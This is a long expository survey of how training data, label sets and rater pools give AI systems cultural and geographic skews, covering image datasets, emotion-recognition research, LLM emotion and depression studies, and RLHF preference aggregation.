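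A different detector had already classified every page in the collection as English. Some of the East Asian pages scored low because the software mistook local names or products for another language, and others because they repeated the same content in Chinese. An English page from a company in Taipei could therefore be left out of an English corpus. Common Crawl uses the same detector for its language statistics, according to its documentation, so those may contain similar errors. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), released in February, tests language detectors on web text in 109 languages.

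A site's topic often affected its quality-filter scores more than its region did. Filters gave low scores to pages that list products, and 29% of the East Asian sites belonged to a group about equipment and product quality. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output. After they controlled for topic and length, all the language detectors still gave Asian pages the lowest scores, so the loss from language detection does depend on region. Even in this English-only collection, India was the third most common country, after the United States and the United Kingdom.

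### Where the photographs come from

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, tried to identify the country each picture came from in ImageNet and Open Images, a collection of nine million photographs that Google released in 2016. About 45% of the ImageNet pictures they could place came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Of those they could place in Open Images, 32% came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe together accounted for 60%. They could place only about two million of the Open Images pictures, and these may not be typical of the rest.

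COCO, a third standard collection, consists of images of everyday scenes. More than 80% of its images are from North America or Europe, according to earlier work cited in *See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024).

Shankar and colleagues then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures on the web that fitted certain labels and showed their own community. A network trained on ImageNet often labelled the Indian bridegrooms "chain mail". ImageNet has a category for bridegrooms, so the likely fault was sample skew. The study also found category skew in labels such as "infielder", a baseball position, for which the Hyderabad helpers had trouble finding any local picture.

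Newer collections are far larger, but their pictures come from a similar mix of countries. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of captioned pictures that developers use to train image models: Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual 12M. They took captions that mentioned any of 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses, and discarded pictures that didn't show the subject. They used a language model to match place names in the captions to countries. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the pictures they could match to a country, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%.

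More than half the captions gave no location, and among captions for kitchens, over 80% gave none. People may be more likely to name the place when advertising a hotel or remembering a holiday than when showing an ordinary room, so the pictures with a known location could differ from the others.

The ranking of countries also depends on the method used to count them. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, searched the captions of a related collection for country names and the matching adjectives. China appeared most often, followed by France, the United States and India. But an American who photographs a street in Chicago will probably write "Chicago", which this search misses, and "French windows" is counted as a mention of France. Basu and colleagues' method handles the first problem, so its ranking is more believable.

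The number of pictures a country has in Re-LAION correlates strongly with the size of its economy (0.84) and only weakly with its population (0.26) or its output per person (0.22). "Western" is only a rough description of this skew, because Japan and China also have large economies. More pictures do not always bring more variety, since Norway has more than Mexico, but they mostly show mountains, views and bridges. Variety in the data can also disappear in training. Stable Diffusion is an image generator trained on an earlier version of this collection. When Basu and colleagues asked it for cars in India, it produced old and battered ones, although the real photographs showed all sorts.

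### Recognition in rich and poor homes

The best-known test of how this skew affects accuracy uses Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world that records each family's country and monthly income. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six recognition systems, including those of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, on 117 kinds of object from 264 homes in 54 countries. Human judges counted a system as correct if any of its top five guesses matched the object's label.

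Object-recognition accuracy was about 10% lower for photographs from homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those from homes with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia and Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. For a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal, the systems' guesses included "bread", "cheese" and "food". The people who judged the guesses all lived in the United States, which could have affected the results, although DeVries and colleagues thought the effect was very small.

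The effects of income and country are hard to separate. A wealthy family in Nairobi may own the same kind of refrigerator and liquid soap as one in Lyon, while a poor family in eastern Europe may own neither. DeVries and colleagues found signs that income had a separate effect, so some of the apparent Western bias is a bias towards wealthier people.

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) reports a much wider gap for a model trained on English captions, which had to sort Dollar Street pictures into ImageNet categories. The model was right for 29.9% of pictures from the poorest homes (up to $200 a month) and 62.4% from the richest (above $1,998). The systems tested in 2019 had five guesses and lenient human judges, while this model had to match a fixed label, so the wider gap doesn't mean that recognition had got worse. The paper also cites research that found much slower progress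 on such worldwide tests than on ImageNet.

Their models were fairly small, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. For that year, the geographic origin of the training data is better documented than the systems' accuracy, and Basu and colleagues' figures show that the original cause, geographically skewed data, remains.

### What English-only captions remove

Pouget and colleagues focused mainly on a filter that many developers of caption-trained models use, which keeps only pictures with English captions. This changes which countries appear. For example, among the Re-LAION pictures that Basu and colleagues could match to a location, South America accounts for 1.8% of those with English captions but 26.4% of those with Spanish captions.

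To measure the effect, Pouget and colleagues trained models on three versions of a Google collection: only the pictures with English captions, the pictures with captions in any language, and those same pictures with every caption translated into English. All the models had the same design and processed the same number of examples. The table compares the English-only version with the translated one, so the language of the captions does not differ.

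| Accuracy | English captions only | All captions, translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, all homes | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |

The English-only model misidentified Tehran's Milad Tower as Toronto's CN Tower. Removing the English-only filter narrowed the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes on Dollar Street from 32.5 to 27.4 points. Accuracy rose most for the poorest homes, but more than four-fifths of the gap remained.

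The ImageNet scores help explain why developers adopted the filter. If they judge a model by a test whose pictures are mostly Western, discarding data from the rest of the world looks like an improvement. Developers can also combine the two datasets. When Pouget and colleagues gave the English-only data five times the weight of the worldwide data, the model scored 70.3% on ImageNet and 46.4% on landmarks, which is nearly half of the possible gain on landmarks with almost no loss on ImageNet.

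A filter can favour English without any rule about language. Developers often filter data by using an existing model to score how well each caption fits its picture, and that model usually works best in English. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) estimate that English captions make up about a third of a raw crawl but most of what is left after this filtering. They translated the captions of 128 million pictures into English before filtering, so that captions in other languages could be judged on equal terms. Accuracy on GeoDE, a set of photographs of common objects from six world regions, rose by 4.2% on average and by 5.5% for Africa.

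The gain came from the new selection of pictures, not from having all the text in one language. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by filtering the original captions first and translating them afterwards, which kept the old selection of pictures. Accuracy in the worst-scoring region of GeoDE then fell slightly, from 68.8% to 66.8%, whereas with the new selection it rose to 70.9%.

Unlike Pouget and colleagues, they also saw ImageNet accuracy rise, from 31.6% to 32.9%. This may be because their much smaller collection had too few good English examples, and the non-English ones added more.

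### The same pictures with different text

The gap may also come from text, because many current systems join an image network to a language model that has already learned from text alone. Ananthram and colleagues tested whether the language of that text affects how a system interprets pictures. They compared the West, defined as North America and western Europe, with East Asia. They measured bias by dividing the score on Western material by the score on East Asian material, so 1 means equal performance and 2 means the score was twice as high on Western material.

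The researchers built systems on two language models of the same size, each pretrained on two trillion tokens. Llama 2, from Meta, was pretrained mostly on English text, while Baichuan 2, from a Chinese company, was pretrained on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. The researchers added the same image network to both and gave them the same further training on pictures. They then tested the systems on three tasks: naming Dollar Street objects, answering questions about photographs, and choosing the emotion that a painting evokes. For the paintings, the correct answer was the emotion that most English-speaking or most Chinese-speaking annotators had chosen.

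| Western score divided by East Asian score | Llama 2 (mostly English) | Baichuan 2 (English and Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs, asked in Chinese | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Emotions in paintings, asked in Chinese | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Emotions in paintings, asked in English | 2.20 | 1.98 |

For questions about photographs, the table compares English-speaking countries with China. With a wider set of countries, the ratio fell less, from 1.29 to 1.16. Ananthram and colleagues report no significant fall for naming household objects. Adding Chinese captions later, when the systems learned to handle pictures, made no consistent difference to the factual tasks, so it wasn't a substitute for a large amount of Chinese text in pretraining.

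Since the pictures and the image network were the same, the difference must come from the language models. But the proportion of Chinese in their training text may not be the cause, because Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 also differ in their sources, filters and post-training, and these influences can't be separated with only one model of each kind. A stronger test would train several models from scratch and vary only the share of Chinese text.

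The ratio can fall because a system gets better on East Asian material or because it gets worse on Western material. The Western and Chinese questions about photographs also came from different collections, which may not be equally difficult, so a ratio of 1.17 doesn't prove that some bias remains. The fall from 1.50 is more informative, because both systems answered the same questions. But the fall concerns only the interpretation of pictures, and some Chinese and Arabic models still score as Western on surveys of values.

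### Separating the sample from the list

None of these experiments changed the list of categories, so they can't show how much of a gap is due to sample skew and how much to category skew. A two-by-two test could. Suppose the property company from earlier finds that its system labels rooms in Malaysian homes badly. It trains four versions:

1. The original photographs with the original list.
2. Malaysian photographs in place of some of the others, with the original list.
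3. The original photographs, relabelled from a list that Malaysian residents have revised.
4. Both the Malaysian photographs and the revised list.

The total number of photographs has to stay the same, or an improvement might only reflect more data. The two lists should also be about equally long, because a shorter list is easier to guess from. Malaysian residents who had no part in the revision judge every answer on new photographs, accepting only names as specific as the ones they would use themselves. If the company scored each version against that version's own list, the standard would change along with the system.

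The accuracies in this table are invented, to show what three different causes would look like:

| Version | Only the sample is skewed | Only the list is skewed | Both are skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, original list | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Malaysian photographs, original list | 85% | 61% | 68% |
| Original photographs, revised list | 60% | 84% | 65% |
| Malaysian photographs, revised list | 85% | 85% | 88% |

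In the last column, the photographs alone add 8 points and the list alone adds 5, but together they add 28. The system needs enough pictures of wet kitchens to learn from, and annotators need a label for wet kitchens so that they don't have to file those pictures under "other". A company that tried only one remedy would wrongly conclude that the problem lay elsewhere.

Pouget and colleagues' experiment corresponds to the first two rows, because they changed the data but kept ImageNet's categories for the Dollar Street pictures. The remaining 27.4-point gap between rich and poor homes could come from those categories, from a shortage of pictures of poor homes across the whole web, or from dark and crowded rooms that are harder to recognise whatever categories are used.

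The hardest case for the two-by-two test is a label in Dollar Street. DeVries and colleagues note that a few of the dataset's categories are defined by an object's function, so "refrigerator" in a poor household may mean a pot that keeps food cool. A system that answers "pot" is then marked wrong. Accuracy would rise if the developers added many such pictures labeled "refrigerator", but it would also rise if they added "cooling pot" to the list of categories and corrected the labels. The test therefore can't show whether the sample or the list was at fault.

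Which repair is right depends on whether a refrigerator is a kind of machine or anything that keeps food cool, and that can't be determined from the numbers. Grouping by purpose makes homes at every income comparable, which was the point of Dollar Street. But if the families call the object a pot and would never group it with an electric refrigerator, the label is an imposed etic, and the test has penalised the system for giving the same answer as the families. Researchers would need to ask them what they call the object and what they think it belongs with. Only a few of the categories raise this problem, so they are unlikely to account for the whole gap between rich and poor homes.

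## Emotion and illness labels, and how a model can confirm what it was taught

The label "anger" on a picture of a scowl is much harder to check than the label "refrigerator" on a picture of a cooling pot. A researcher can ask the family that owns the pot what it is, but the scowling person may have been angry, deep in thought or squinting at the sun, and usually nobody recorded which. Software that recognises emotions in faces therefore learns from what annotators believe they see, and they usually choose from a list of emotion words. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such lists fit people everywhere.

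### Choosing an emotion from a list

According to *basic emotion theory*, a few emotions have facial expressions that people in all cultures make and recognise. The American psychologist Paul Ekman, its best-known advocate, listed six (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and later added contempt.

The usual test is *forced choice*. An actor poses the expression expected for an emotion, such as a scowl for anger. Participants see the photograph next to a list of emotions and have to pick one. With six options, random guessing would give the expected answer about 17% of the time. In a version that needs no reading, participants hear a very short story, such as one about an insult, and choose the matching face from two or three photographs.

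Scores on these tests are high. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) cites a 2002 meta-analysis in which 95% of the studies used forced choice. Western participants gave the expected answer about 85% of the time, and people from cultures less similar to the United States, such as Japan, Malaysia and Ethiopia, about 72%. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes a test in the other direction, in which Ekman asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised the expressions with high accuracy.

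Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is a leading critic of the theory. One of her objections is that the list rules out most of the answers people might give, such as that the person in the photograph is confused, is reacting to a bad pun or has gas. But this alone doesn't explain a score of 72%, because people who saw no connection between the faces and the words would have answered at random.

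Barrett also argues that the task can teach participants the expected answers. The same words and photographs recur, so participants can work by elimination. In some studies of remote communities, the experimenters also grouped the questions by emotion and let participants continue only after they had explained the story "correctly". To test how much people can learn this way, researchers invented vocal sounds for emotion categories that are not universal and tested Americans, Chinese people and the Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. All three groups matched the sounds to the categories more often than chance, at rates similar to those in earlier studies that seemed to show universal recognition. Those earlier scores are therefore weak evidence of universality. The experiment has less bearing on the New Guinea study in which participants made the faces themselves.

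### Sorting faces without a list

In *Perceptions of emotion from facial expressions are not culturally universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) removed the list. Gendron travelled to a remote part of Namibia to work with the Himba, who had had little contact with Western culture. She gave participants 36 photographs of six people, each posing six expressions, and asked them to sort the pictures into piles of similar expressions (Medical Xpress, 2014). If everyone sees the same six emotions, participants should make six piles, one for each emotion.

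The Americans' piles had some features of this pattern, but the Himba's did not. According to Popular Science's *Facial Expressions Aren't As Universal As Scientists Have Thought*, Himba participants named their piles after actions, such as "laughing", while Americans named theirs after emotions. But both groups separated pleasant expressions from unpleasant ones and calm faces from excited ones.

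When the researchers supplied cues to the emotion concepts, both groups' piles came closer to the expected pattern, though large cultural differences remained. A list of emotion words on the screen gives such cues to annotators who label faces for a computer system. Their labels will probably look more consistent across cultures than unprompted judgements would.

Teaching people the English concept of anger and then testing them can't show that they already had it, so success in such a task is weak evidence for universal concepts. The LessWrong post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* points out that free sorting has a weakness too. If people sort freely and don't make six piles, that is good evidence against the claim that everyone naturally divides faces into the same six emotions. But it is poor evidence against the weaker claim that certain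 facial movements tend to go with certain feelings everywhere, because people can recognise differences they don't sort by, just as someone who sorts cards into red and black can still tell a king from a queen.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on how people make and interpret facial expressions. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that how people express an emotion varies a great deal between cultures, between situations and even between people in the same situation. One facial movement can also express several emotions, or none. A system that labels every scowl "anger" will therefore make many mistakes in Boston as well as in Namibia, and only some of the problem is cultural.

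Defenders of the theory weigh the evidence differently. Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, co-wrote a reply to Barrett in the Huffington Post that cited nearly 200 replications using word lists and a study in which people answered freely. The replications don't answer Barrett's objection, because they use the word lists she objects to. The free answers are more relevant, but Barrett counts 11 articles since 2008 that used less restrictive methods in small-scale societies and found considerable variation.

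Emotion labels are also hard to translate. Lindquist (2022) cites research suggesting that only 22% of languages have a word roughly equivalent to "fear" and only 13% have one for "surprise". These figures are probably too low, because dictionaries of small languages are incomplete. People can also recognise a feeling for which they have no single word. But a company that wants annotators in 50 countries to use the same label set will have to explain some of its labels, and annotators may learn the category from the explanation.

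### Sixteen expressions in six million videos

A much larger study seemed to avoid the problems of posed photographs and small samples. Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used neural networks to find out whether people in different parts of the world make similar faces in similar situations. The article appeared in *Nature*, and Alan Cowen, its first author, was a visiting researcher at Google at the time. The accounts of Barrett and of Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* give the main steps:

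1. English speakers in India looked for YouTube videos that were likely to contain emotional expressions.
2. English-speaking raters in India labelled 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long. They chose from 29 emotion words, "neutral" and "unsure", and gave 273,599 ratings in total.
3. The researchers trained a network to predict these ratings from the faces. They dropped labels that it predicted badly or that overlapped with others, and kept 16, including awe, doubt, pain and triumph.
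4. A second network sorted three million videos from 144 countries into 653 social contexts, such as weddings, fireworks and weight lifting.
5. The researchers ran the expression network on the same videos and measured how strongly each expression went with each context in 12 world regions.

The associations were 70% preserved across the regions. "Triumph" often occurred with sporting events, "amusement" with practical jokes and "pain" with weight lifting. Neighbouring regions, such as Africa and the Middle East, were sometimes especially similar, but a region often resembled the world average more than it resembled any of its neighbours.

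The second network might have used people's faces to identify the context, which would have created an association automatically. The researchers therefore had a network identify the context of another three million videos from their written titles and descriptions alone. It distinguished 1,953 contexts, and the associations were similar but slightly weaker. The researchers also checked whether race had an influence, using four racial categories, although Khan and Fu showed that the labels in such schemes can mean different things in different data sets.

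### The circularity objection

Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study when it came out, later described its method as "ethnocentrism embedded in code". Her objection has four steps:

1. The raters had to choose from emotion words that the researchers supplied, and could not describe a face as, for example, a scowl.
2. The raters all lived in one country, and the researchers treated their choices as correct without any way to check what the people in the videos felt.
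3. The network learned to reproduce those choices, so it can describe a face only in terms of those labels.
4. The researchers then ran the network on videos from around the world, so it was bound to find the same categories everywhere.

Each step is sound, but if Ethiopians have an expression that the raters had no word for, the network would have scored it as a mixture of the 16 or missed it. The number 16 came from the supplied list after the researchers removed some of its entries, so the worldwide videos are no evidence that there are 16 kinds of expression rather than 10 or 40.

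However, the study's main finding is about contexts, and the method did not guarantee it. Suppose that people in South America made the "triumph" face at football matches and people in East Asia made it at funerals. The network would still have used its 16 labels in both places, but the associations would have differed and the 70% figure would have been much lower. The network that identified contexts from text had no access to the faces. The result is therefore evidence that some facial movements go with similar situations in many parts of the world.

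It is not evidence that English emotion words are the right way to group those movements. Suppose the raters had chosen from a list of actions, such as "laughing" and "staring", like the names that Himba participants gave their piles. If people everywhere laugh at practical jokes, the label "laughing" would go with practical jokes in all 12 regions, so both lists would pass the test. To choose between such lists, researchers could ask people in several cultures to draw up lists of equal length, then train a network on each list and see which list's associations with contexts vary least between regions.

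Information about the context may also have leaked into the ratings. The raters saw a box around each face, but they could also see the rest of the scene. A rater who saw a shouting man in a stadium might have chosen "triumph" because of the stadium. The network could then have learned what faces at stadiums look like, including caps and face paint, and gone on to "find" triumph at sporting events. Identifying the contexts from text doesn't fix this, because the ratings stay the same.

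The study also does not show what anyone felt. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who reviewed the article for *Nature*, told Scientific American that there is no one-to-one mapping between expressions and emotions. Cowen agreed, saying that the same face at a sporting event might go with a more positive feeling in one culture than in another.

### The follow-up in six countries

*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) dealt with several of these problems. The team, which included Cowen and Keltner, recruited 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Each participant looked at some of 4,659 pictures of facial expressions, imitated them in front of a webcam, and rated what each expression meant on a list of 48 emotions and mental states. This produced 423,193 photographs.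 Another 7,957 people rated photographs from their own country. Participants used Chinese in China, Amharic in Ethiopia, Spanish in Venezuela and English in the other three countries.

The researchers trained a network to predict each country's average ratings from the webcam photographs. The network received only the imitator's face, so it could no longer use clues from the original picture, such as a stadium. It also had a separate set of 48 outputs for each country and no information about which words were translations of each other. A face that meant "joy" in one country could therefore have turned out to mean "sadness" in another.

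The analysis found 28 dimensions, which are patterns of facial movement that had a reliable meaning in at least one country. Brooks and colleagues count 21 of them as largely universal. For 12 of these, including anger, fear and boredom, direct translations matched in all six countries. Another four had similar meanings across countries, such as "contemplation" in some and "doubt" in others. The remaining five were not statistically significant in Ethiopia, so calling them universal is generous, though Ethiopia also had the fewest participants. One expression meant "awkwardness" in three countries, "determination" in Ethiopia and "craving" in Venezuela.

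The average pattern accounted for 63% of the variation between countries in what the 28 dimensions meant. The other 37% combines cultural differences, imperfect translations and sampling error, which the study can't separate.

This is better evidence than the *Nature* study, because raters in different countries could have disagreed. But everyone chose from the same 48 concepts, so the study could not reveal a category that Amharic speakers use but the list lacks. Many of the original pictures also came from web searches for emotion words. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that the list may leave out meanings that vary by culture, and that almost all of the world's languages remain untested.

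They also have a commercial interest in the answer. The article's first affiliation is Hume AI, a New York company that develops software for measuring emotional expression, and *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science* lists Cowen as the company's chief scientist. Such software is easier to sell worldwide if facial expressions mean the same thing everywhere. The team has published its summary data and code, so independent researchers can check the analysis.

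Srinivasan and Martinez (2021) started from facial muscles instead. They searched the web for emotion words in six languages, downloaded more than seven million pictures of faces, and coded which muscles were active in each. Only 35 combinations appeared in all six languages, and Barrett stresses that none was an expression that basic emotion theory predicts. Brooks and colleagues cite what appears to be the same research as support for their view, since dozens of combinations reliably accompany emotion words in several languages. Both readings fit the results. People seem to share some expressions across cultures, but these don't match Ekman's list well.

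### Sharper emotion categories than people have

Language models can learn about emotions from text without being given a list of them. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) tests how sharply they separate one emotion from another. The researchers wrote 270 everyday scenarios for 15 emotions, partly with the help of GPT-4o. Each prompt gave a situation to imagine and the emotion it had caused. The participants, 72 people in the United States and eight models, a mix of older and leading ones, rated the situations from 1 to 11 on 17 *appraisals*, which are judgements such as how pleasant a situation was or how much effort it took.

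Each scenario's 17 numbers place it as a point in a 17-dimensional space. The researchers compared the distance between different emotions with the spread of points within each emotion. In all eight models, the emotions were further apart than in the human data, and the points within each emotion were closer together. The models treated different occasions for guilt, for example, as more alike than people did.

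A simple classifier trying to identify the emotion from the 17 ratings scored between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models' ratings and 0.26 on people's, where 1 is perfect. The models also resembled one another more than random groups of people did.

Some of the gap may come from the study's design. A model rated all 270 scenarios, while each person rated 30, or about two per emotion. The human score for each scenario is the average of about four people's ratings, and different people rated different scenarios. Individuals differed consistently in how they used the ratings, so combining their answers would blur the categories even if each person's own categories were sharp. The paper reports controls for noise in the human data, but two scenarios per emotion are too few to show how sharply any one person separates guilt from shame.

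The researchers also used saved versions of Olmo 3, an open model, to look for when in training the sharp categories appear. The spread within each emotion was already low after pretraining. The distance between emotions was at first smaller than in the human data, and it grew most during a later stage of training on text rich in reasoning. Post-training hardly changed either measure. So in this one small model, the pattern did not come from the raters who judge a model's answers.

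None of this shows a Western bias, because all the human participants lived in the United States. If the models had copied American emotion categories, their categories would have been about as blurred as the Americans'. Telling a model to answer as a person of a given nationality barely changed the structure of its ratings. This is the finding most relevant to culture, but the researchers had removed cultural references from the scenarios, so nationality had little to affect.

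### The same events in six countries

In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 questions about how you would feel in situations that might evoke different emotions in different cultures, such as not tipping a waiter. They translated the questions from English into Arabic, Amharic, German, Hindi and Spanish. At least five people in each of six countries answered each question with joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the majority's choice became the correct answer for that country.

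The countries often disagreed. Majority answers matched on 55% of the questions in the closest pairs (the United Arab Emirates with Ethiopia and with Germany), but on only 29% between Germany and India. The table shows how often four models gave a country's majority answer when the question was in English and named no country. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

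| Model | US | Germany | Mexico | UAE | Ethiopia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 46% | 63% | 55% | 48% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 39% | 60% | 51% | 49% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 53% | 39% | 59% | 51% | 48% | 39% |
| Ministral 8B | 66% | 56% | 59% | 60% | 50% | 38% |

Belay and colleagues conclude that the models represent the United States, Mexico and Germany best. The results for India fit that conclusion. Three of the four models in the table also matched Mexicans best, but the same three matched Ethiopians better than Germans.

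The German scores probably have more to do with the label "neutral", which was the majority answer to 87% of the questions in Germany. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 87%, while the best of the 11 models that Belay and colleagues tested reached 72%, even when the prompt named Germany. A low score for Germany may therefore mean only that a model tends to predict that events make people feel something. German annotators may also use their word for "emotion" only for stronger feelings, in which case the difference between their answers and the model's is more about the label than about the event.

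The published examples suggest that naming a country often made little difference to GPT-4's answers. Asked about an arranged marriage without the person's consent, GPT-4 answered "anger" for all six countries. Most people in the United States and the Emirates also chose "anger", but people in the other four countries mostly chose "neutral". GPT-4 also predicted guilt everywhere for failing to tip, which matched the American answers but not the German ones. These look like American answers applied to everyone. But GPT-4 also predicted anger everywhere at an insult to someone's religion, and there the American majority had chosen "neutral". A few selected examples can't show which pattern is more common.

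The test's own categories are skewed. The instructions told annotators to label shame as "guilt" and love as "joy". If people in one country would feel ashamed of something and people in another would feel guilty about it, the test records agreement. Belay and colleagues acknowledge that six labels are too few.

### Symptoms of depression

Illness labels raise a similar problem, because a patient's account of what is wrong has to fit a diagnostic manual. Clinical studies have found that Western patients with depression tend to report psychological symptoms, such as sadness, while many East Asian patients emphasise *somatic* (bodily) ones, such as tiredness or pain. In one study, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients came to the clinic with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians.

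Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether language models reproduce this difference. They asked five models to choose the symptoms of, for example, "an American person with depression" from a list of 14 taken from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual. Five of the 14 were somatic. They compared three Western countries (the United States, Canada and Australia) with three Eastern ones (Japan, China and India). The models chose one, three or five symptoms at a time, with or without an explicit instruction to consider the person's culture, which made 30 combinations of model and prompt. They ran each prompt 100 times for each country.

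With English prompts, only three of the 30 combinations showed the clinical pattern. When the models could choose three or five symptoms, the difference between Eastern and Western patients was typically only 3 to 5 percentage points. Writing the prompts for Eastern patients in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought the answers closer to the clinical pattern in 15 of the 30 combinations, no more than expected by chance. Only the DeepSeek model improved consistently.

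The models mostly gave the same answer for everyone. Across the English prompts, they chose fatigue and depressed mood about 60% of the time when those were options, and loss of interest about 40%. These are the three symptoms that the World Health Organization's ICD-10 manual treats as most typical of depression, so the models may just have been repeating what textbooks say. They almost never chose suicidal thoughts, perhaps because safety training discourages the subject.

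Sakai and colleagues also removed the nationality from the prompt. If the models had a Western default, their answers for "a person with depression" should have been closer to those for Americans than to those for Japanese people, but there was no consistent difference.

A uniform answer could still come from one culture's medicine. Sakai and colleagues note that the DSM-5 was developed in Western clinics and may not cover the forms that depression takes elsewhere. Around 1980, doctors in China often diagnosed *neurasthenia* (exhaustion, aches and poor sleep) in patients whom American psychiatrists would have considered depressed. If a model has to choose from 14 DSM symptoms of depression, its answers can't show whether it would have grouped these complaints as neurasthenia.

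The clinical pattern is also an uncertain standard, because its strength depends on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires, and because it describes averages over very large groups. A chatbot that had learned this pattern well could do harm if it expected every Japanese user to complain of tiredness and paid less attention when one wrote that she felt worthless.

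## Annotators, majority votes and preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training, raters usually compare a chatbot's whole answers instead of choosing a label from a fixed list, such as six emotions. Training on these comparisons can give the model implicit categories such as "good advice" or "offensive remark". Their content depends on who the raters are and on what developers do when raters disagree.

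### How a rater's judgement reaches the model

OpenAI described the process in unusual detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. *Guidelines.* The researchers wrote instructions that defined a good answer as helpful, truthful and harmless. One asked raters to be sensitive to international differences, for example by not assuming that "football" means American football.
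2. *Recruitment.* They hired contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company.
3. *Qualification test.* Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked sample answers that the researchers had already judged. The researchers favoured candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, though they didn't apply this limit strictly.
4. *Comparison.* Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs.
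5. *Reward model.* The researchers used the pairs to train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score and learns to score the preferred answer higher.
6. *Reinforcement learning.* Training software adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher scores.

The raters were not mostly Western. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. But we can't tell from their nationalities whose standards the model learned, because the qualification test favoured people who judged as OpenAI's researchers did, and about 96% of the data was in English. The test had a legitimate use in screening out people who clicked at random, but a low score could result from either carelessness or a different sense of what is offensive. For many later systems even the nationalities are unknown, because, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out, developers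 disclose little about who annotates most reward-model data.

When several people judge the same item, developers often keep only the most common answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. Taking the most common choice of three raters raised this to 77%. The increase is an improvement if voting removed mistakes, but agreement would also rise if voting removed the choices of raters who consistently wanted a different kind of summary.

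Some tests of cultural knowledge use an even stricter rule. For *JuICE* (2026), annotators from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural errors in models' answers, and the researchers kept an error only if all the human validators agreed. The list is reliable, but it may leave out mistakes that only a minority, such as Bangladesh's Hindus, would notice.

### What a pooled reward model learns

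Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

It follows that A's advantage, r(A) − r(B), equals ln(P / (1 − P)). The advantage is zero if raters are evenly split.

Suppose a couple ask a chatbot where to live after their wedding. Answer A recommends a flat of their own, and answer B recommends moving in with the husband's parents. Eighty per cent of raters prefer A with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer it with probability 0.1. The pooled preference for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which gives A an advantage of ln(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05.

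| Comparisons used for training | Share preferring A | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority group only | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| Minority group only | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Everyone, pooled | 0.74 | +1.05 |
| Majority vote of three random raters | 0.83 | +1.60 |

The pooled score understates the majority's preference and reverses the minority's. A language model trained to produce high-scoring answers will tend to recommend the flat to everyone, including people who would choose B nine times out of ten. Taking a majority vote among three raters before training makes this worse, partly because about half of the panels (0.8³ = 51%) would include nobody from the minority.

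The pooled figure would also be 0.74 if every rater preferred A with probability 0.74. To tell a divided population from a mildly undecided one, a developer has to record who made each choice and collect several choices from each person.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects raters' choices but that the reward model never receives. The paper proves that, given enough data and evenly sampled pairs, a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives.

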